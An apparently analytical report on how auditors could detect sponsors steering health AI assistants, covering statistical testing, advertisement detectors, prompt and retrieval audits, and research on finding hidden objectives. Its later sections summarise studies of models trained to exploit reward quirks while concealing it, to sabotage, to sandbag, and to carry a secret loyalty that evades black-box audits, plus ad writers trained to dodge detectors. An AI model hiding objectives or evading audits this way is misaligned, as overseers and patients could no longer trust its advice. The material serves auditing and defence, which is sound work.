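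All three errors made the models look more honest than they were. A coding error can also make steering appear where there is none if it affects one condition more than the other. After the corrections, three AI judges read the same 1,000 answers and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. An auditor who used the strictest judge before a deal and the most lenient one after it would measure a 24-point rise even if the answers had not changed. Unreadable answers can also distort the comparison. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, the software could read every answer from one model in the main experiment but could not read 32% of that model's answers in the repeat runs. If such failures are more common when the model recommends A, dropping the unreadable answers lowers A's measured share.

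Simple word searches can misclassify answers. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of certain study tools or lenders as promotion, even in a sentence advising against them. After reading 30 answers, they estimated the resulting error rate at below 2%, but 30 answers without a mistake are consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. An auditor should read a larger random sample from each condition, including answers that the software marked as empty or unclear, and use the same judge throughout.

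### Software that detects advertisements

A program that detected sponsored text could save an auditor much of this counting. Ordinary ad blockers don't help much, because they mostly match web addresses. Pouryousef and colleagues found that a standard blocklist matched only 4.5% of the advertising links that tools returned to AI agents.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained programs to find advertisements from the wording alone. They used 44,727 answers from AI search engines, 13,996 of which contained an advertisement inserted by a language model. They then tested the programs on new advertisements, including covert ones that used rational arguments to promote a product. The table gives the share of advertisements that four of the programs found.

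| Detector | Advertisements like those in training | Covert, rational advertisements by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling individual words | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling individual words | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector also gave few false alarms, about 10 among 4,316 answers without advertisements. But almost a third of the test answers contained an advertisement. If only one in 1,000 did, a set of 100,000 answers would contain 100 advertisements, and the detector would find nearly all of them but also raise roughly 200 false alarms. Most of its alarms would be false, and someone would have to check each one.

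Sponsors could also adapt. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes a detector and an advertisement writer trained against each other, with the writer learning to avoid detection. A deployer could do the same with any publicly available detector.

A more basic limit is that all these advertisements were text inserted into a finished answer, whereas a sponsor can steer an assistant without adding any text. If a sponsor's instruction leads an assistant to recommend medicine A instead of B, the sentence recommending A may be identical to one the assistant would have written for another patient anyway. No detector that reads one answer at a time can tell the two apart. Heineking and colleagues offer a good tool for finding inserted promotion, but finding a bias toward one of several acceptable medicines still requires counting how often the assistant recommends each one across many answers.

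### Steering by what the assistant asks or leaves out

An assistant can also steer a patient before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask. Suppose drug A is one tablet a day but causes drowsiness, while drug B is three tablets a day and doesn't. An assistant working for A's maker asks, "Which matters more to you, taking it once a day or the size of the tablet?" A lorry driver who cares most about staying alert truthfully answers "once a day". The assistant then recommends A, which fits everything the driver has said.

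Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used invented shoppers to test whether the question an assistant asks can favor a sponsor. Each of 40 cases had two products with different strengths and a shopper with fixed priorities. One model asked the shopper a single question, and a second model, which did not know about the sponsor, recommended a product. The second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question designed to bring up that product's strength and leave out its rival's. The targeted question made the result worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

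When Li told the questioning model only that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product and that the model should stay helpful, nothing changed. A similarly mild cue had a large effect in the flight experiments, but the model that received that cue also made the recommendation. Li's test shows that this kind of steering can work, but it was small and all its cases used the same simple pattern, so it doesn't show how often the steering would work.

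When an AI judge checked only whether the final recommendation fitted the conversation, it approved all 20 of the targeted cases it reviewed, although five had clearly served the shopper badly. When it checked whether the assistant's question had covered the important trade-off, it marked all 20 as failing. An auditor therefore has to code the assistant's questions as well as its recommendation.

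Li points out that an outsider reading a real person's conversation can't know what that person would have wanted. An auditor can avoid this problem by inventing patients and giving them fixed priorities. The patients would answer truthfully but volunteer nothing, and the auditor would record which priorities the assistant asks about. If the assistant regularly asks about A's strengths and rarely about A's drawbacks, the auditor has found a difference that a single-question test would miss.

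The auditor should keep a similar record of what the answer leaves out. For each acceptable medicine, the auditor can note whether the answer mentions it, how much space it gets, which of its side effects are listed and whether it comes with an order button. The bookshop chatbots, for example, steered people through the descriptions alone. The record should also include the type of medicine, because the opioid alert helped its sponsor without naming a brand.

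### What a positive result proves

A well-run test can show that the assistant recommends A more often in one condition than in another, by an amount that chance would rarely produce. The strength of that evidence depends on how many comparisons the auditor made. An auditor who tests 100 medicines at 5% significance should expect about five false alarms even if nobody is steering the assistant. Monaco and colleagues used a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and an auditor can also retest any medicine that stands out, using new cases.

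An increase in A's share does not prove that anyone paid, because a new trial, a change of search company, a publisher's licence or a model update could also cause it. It does not prove intent either, because a company can create a preference by accident, for example by training on examples that often mention A. The auditor can rule out some of these explanations, but a contract and an accident can produce the same answers.

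A negative result does not rule out sponsor influence. A test with 236 independent answers per condition would usually miss a three-point shift, so the auditor should report the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Hundreds of similar questions from new accounts are also easy to spot, so a deployer might recognise the test and turn the sponsorship off for those accounts.

A difference can still be large enough to justify asking the company for an explanation. In the European Union, outsiders may now have more ways to get one from OpenAI. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and to rules on giving researchers access to data.

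## Audits with access to prompts, models and contracts

An auditor inside the company can measure how often the assistant recommends medicine A without the sponsor's influence. The auditor removes the sponsor's contribution, asks the same questions again, and subtracts the new share of answers recommending A from the original share to find the sponsor's effect. How hard it is to remove the sponsor's contribution depends on where it is in the system.

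### Taking the sponsor out

A system prompt is the easiest part to audit. The auditor needs every version, the dates when it was in use, and the code that assembles it, because a product may add text according to the user's location or question. If one version contains an instruction to mention A first, the auditor deletes that line and reruns the questions. A line may also favor A without naming it, as "Prefer once-daily tablets" would if A were the only once-daily tablet. The auditor may therefore have to delete each line in turn and see which deletion lowers A's share.

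Inside access can also reduce the number of questions an audit needs. An outsider needs about 373 independent answers per condition to detect a rise from 35% to 45%. Someone who can see the model's output probabilities can start the reply with "I'd pick" and read off the probability of each name. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared brands this way. The method isn't fully reliable. In one of Parikh's models, the probabilities shifted one training stage before the brands the model wrote did.

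To test retrieval, the auditor sets any ranking bonus to zero and repeats the search on a copy of the index from the same date. If B's trial moves back above A's, the bonus had changed the order. This step doesn't require running the language model, but the auditor can then run the model on both sets of documents to find out whether the recommendation changes too. Repeating the search can't find a trial that the deployer never put in the collection, so the auditor should also compare the collection with an independent index of the medical literature. The test also fails if the deployer trained its ranking software to prefer A's documents, because then there is no bonus to set to zero.

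Fine-tuning is the hardest case. The auditor can put the same questions to the fine-tuned model and its original, but the difference includes everything that the training changed. Parikh studied three open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each copy had to choose between the market leader, such as Nike for running shoes, and the brand that models generally recommend, such as Brooks. Training on preferred and rejected answers moved the choice towards the recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of training answers for one family of models, the recommended brand appeared in a preferred answer only three times. There is no sign that anyone paid for the shift. An auditor who found that medicine A had gained ten points after this kind of training therefore could not conclude that a sponsor was responsible.

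Parikh suspects that models pick up brand preferences from the AI judges that decide which answers count as better. One model's judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and training moved that model's choices about eight points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. An audit should therefore cover the judge and its instructions as well as the training examples. The cleanest comparison would be with a second copy of the model, trained on the same material without the suspicious part, but that means paying for another training run.

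Reading the training examples will catch a crude scheme, such as a set in which 60% of the approved answers recommend A for no clinical reason, but it can miss a subtle one. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased texts on other subjects. A second model trained on the paraphrases became 19 points more likely to prefer dolphins, and 18 points more likely even when the texts contradicted the preference. Filtering the text for mentions of dolphins would not have helped, but a record of which model wrote the paraphrases might have. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from cases in which both models were copies of the same model.

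Researchers have partial methods for detecting a model's hidden preferences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) revealed one by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that recovers a description of the hidden trait from ratings that look unrelated to it. An auditor who doesn't have the original model can try to build a substitute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a public model to imitate the suspect model on harmless text, then looks for prompts to which the two respond differently.

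### Searching without a suspect

All these comparisons are easier if the auditor already suspects medicine A. To test whether auditors can find a hidden objective without such a hint, researchers have trained one into a model and asked other people to look for it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, which Anthropic ran in March 2025. Anthropic taught a model 52 invented quirks of the software that scores answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. The model then learned to exploit these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data worked out the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

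Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an open-weight one so that others could practise auditing it. After being trained to conceal its secret, the model almost never revealed it, even to a questioner who already knew it. However, one internal feature became active whenever the model exploited a quirk. The researchers did not run an auditing contest, so nobody knows whether a team would have understood what the feature meant.

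Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further by comparing the rebuilt model with its original. They ran both on ordinary web text unrelated to the 52 quirks and listed the words whose scores the training had raised most often. "Chocolate" came near the top, and the list pointed to at least a third of the quirks. Spanish text revealed a quirk that English text had not. The method needs the models' output scores but not their weights. An auditor of a health assistant would presumably do best to use medical text and look for drug names.

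An audit at the UK's AI Security Institute was less successful. The institute had one team build models that deliberately did badly on certain tests, and it studied ten ways of detecting them. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly.

Anthropic's audit of January 2026 was more successful but also easier. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who read the most suspicious of them identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries and average scores hid the few damning conversations. Averages would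 also hide a sponsor's influence if it affected only advice about one disease.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It used 56 models built with 14 different hidden behaviours, and an AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. One that pushed the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have.

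The way the researchers had trained the model affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the training method strongly affects how well such tools work. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of the chance of catching a real sponsor.

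### How much a product preference resembles these objectives

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested the case closest to promotion of a sponsor's product. They trained two open models to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Their method learns the internal features that a group of other models share, then examines the features left over in the suspect model. A feature for promoting the dessert ranked first among these in every run. On one of the two models, they also tested two standard methods across the objectives they had planted, and these methods ranked the best matching feature ninth and twelfth.

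The result is impressive, but the researchers had conversations in which the model promoted the dessert to compare with conversations in which it did not. An invented brand also stands out because it is absent from other models' training data. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the comparison models share will look normal. Those models may share a preference for a famous drug.

In the closest medical test, Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, October 2026) fine-tuned a small model to give more aggressive treatment to young patients, lower doses to Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis to women. About 2,000 invented exam questions were enough to train each bias. One of the models trained on the age bias gave the biased answer to roughly three-quarters of the relevant questions. An AI auditor then investigated 163 such models, starting from ten affected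 answers. It was best at recovering the race bias and worst at recovering the age bias. It did much better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor looking for a sponsor's influence would not have this help if the model justified recommending the sponsor's drug only by its once-daily dosing.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested an objective that, like a sponsorship, served one named party. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts that would help a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the relevant conversations. Auditors who questioned the models from outside with five standard techniques never detected it, even when they knew which kind of user triggered it. But when they knew the politician's name, the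 highest detection rate for any technique on the three main models was 17%.

An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven examples that the monitor rated most worrying did promote it. When the share was about 3%, one of the three top-rated examples did. But incitement to violence is easier to recognise in a training example than a sensible recommendation of an acceptable drug, which a monitor has no reason to flag.

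A sponsor's preference is harder to find than most of these objectives, because a ten-point shift isn't visible in any single conversation. But an auditor has far fewer possibilities to consider. Only a handful of companies sell a medicine for a given condition, and the steering has to affect answers to ordinary questions about that condition for the sponsor to benefit. Knowing who paid may therefore help more than any tool for looking inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that such tools' success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally, and a preference bought through subtle ratings might look more like the natural kind.

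### Records that would make steering provable

Most of this work depends on records that companies may not keep or share. Some developers already publish system prompts. Anthropic has posted dated prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

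An earlier episode with Grok is closer to hidden sponsorship. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. No sponsor was involved, but one person had added an instruction that favoured the company's owner. Users learned of it because the model repeated it to them, and a deployer could easily instruct a model not to reveal its instructions.

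These examples cover the developers' own chatbots. A clinic that builds an assistant on Claude writes its own prompt, which Anthropic does not publish. A company unwilling to publish its prompt could deposit each version with an independent body and release only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Using the fingerprint, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the deposited prompt. To check that the product was using that prompt, the auditor could put the same questions to the live product and to a copy running the deposited version. A difference between their answers too large to be chance would mean that something was missing from the deposit.

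A version log would record which prompt, model, index and ranking settings produced each answer. Without it, an auditor can't reconstruct what a patient was told on an earlier date. A list of sources should name each study's funder and anyone other than the deployer who paid for the licence, and note any adjustment to the document's rank.

No register of payments from health companies to deployers yet exists in the form auditors need. The American Open Payments database covers doctors and hospitals but generally not software companies. A useful register would give each payment's date, amount and product, and what the deployer agreed to do. It would also include ownership stakes. If it had an entry for A's maker, an auditor could test one medicine from one date instead of testing 100 and sorting through the false alarms. An entry for Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion would have been a good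 reason to look at the opioid alert. A dishonest company could leave a payment out or call it research, as Purdue and Practice Fusion partly did, but a false entry would be evidence of concealment.

### Documents, witnesses and technical tests

Legal action and a whistleblower, rather than tests of the product, exposed the older schemes. Lawsuits uncovered the papers on hormone therapy and glyphosate, and prosecutors obtained Practice Fusion's emails. David Franklin, a former employee of the company that made the epilepsy drug gabapentin, exposed how it marketed the drug. He sued under the False Claims Act in 1996, and Pfizer, which had since bought the company, agreed in 2004 to pay $430 million.

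A strong case would need both documents and technical tests. Documents prove intent, which no technical test can do, but they are much weaker evidence of effects. Wyeth's documents cannot establish how many prescriptions its ghostwritten articles caused. An auditor who reruns a prompt without the sponsor's line can measure the change in recommendations to within a percentage point or two.

Getting documents through a lawsuit or investigation also depends on somebody having a reason to start one, and a patient who received an acceptable medicine at a slightly higher price will probably never know that a sponsor influenced the advice. A rival drug maker that lost sales might sue, but it would first have to notice the loss and suspect the assistant. The best argument for routine technical audits is that they can be done without waiting for an injury.

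Sponsor influence is easiest to find in a technical audit, and most likely to leak, when it is written into the system prompt, because anyone who can read the instruction will understand it. Influence through retrieval is nearly as easy to find if the company has kept old indexes and settings. If it hasn't, the contract may be the only remaining evidence. Documents and witnesses matter most for fine-tuning, because auditors cannot tell by comparing models whether a preference was accidental or paid for.

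### Objections

Companies will object that prompts and ranking settings are trade secrets, and that publishing them helps people get around safety rules. The safety concern is reasonable for a health assistant, whose prompt may contain rules about overdoses, but depositing the prompt confidentially instead of publishing it would address most of that concern. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company can publish much of its prompt and still compete. Secrecy is harder to justify for payments, because the public interest in knowing who pays for medical advice seems stronger than a sponsor's interest in confidentiality.

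Cost is a more serious objection for small deployers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that human auditors alone may not keep up with the number of models, and that it is hard to show that an audit caught everything. But rerunning a prompt costs little more than generating the answers, and Kocher and colleagues got good results from the first 30 words or word parts of each of 1,000 texts. Retraining a model is expensive, and an auditor could reserve it for cases where cheaper tests and a payment both suggest sponsor influence. A regulator could also exempt assistants with few users, though sponsors might then prefer those assistants.

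Logs of health conversations are extremely sensitive, and requiring companies to keep more of them could harm patients. Auditors mostly don't need records of these conversations, because companies can log version numbers and document identifiers without the patient's words, and auditors can pose questions as invented patients. But such an audit could miss steering that depends on a real patient's history or stored notes.

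Prompts change daily and may differ between users on the same day. A single inspection is therefore nearly worthless, since a deployer could remove a line favoring a sponsor beforehand. This is less of a problem for a continuous log, because prompts are short and software can save every change automatically. The auditor can then check randomly chosen dates as well as dates just after a payment.

| Method | Instructions or advertisements in the context | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
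|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions from outside | Can detect a shift but not its cause | Can detect a shift, but only with a suitable comparison | Can detect a shift; citations omit what the search passed over |
| Dated prompts, rerun with a line removed | Best method; measures the effect | No use | Finds only instructions about which sources to use |
| Comparison with the original model | No use | Measures the whole change, including accidental changes | Useful only if the company trained its ranking software |
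| Training examples, ratings and judges' instructions | No use | Finds crude bias; can miss preferences carried by unrelated text | Useful only if the company trained its ranking software |
| Search of the model's internal features | Little use | Gives clues; success varies greatly | No use |
| Replay with ranking bonuses at zero | No use | No use | Best method; misses documents left out of the collection |
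| Payment register | Identifies the product and date to test | Identifies the product to test; helps separate purchase from accident | Identifies the product to test; should include licence fees paid by sponsors |
| Contracts, emails and witnesses | Prove intent | Best evidence of intent, which tests cannot supply | Prove intent; may be all that remains if old indexes are gone |
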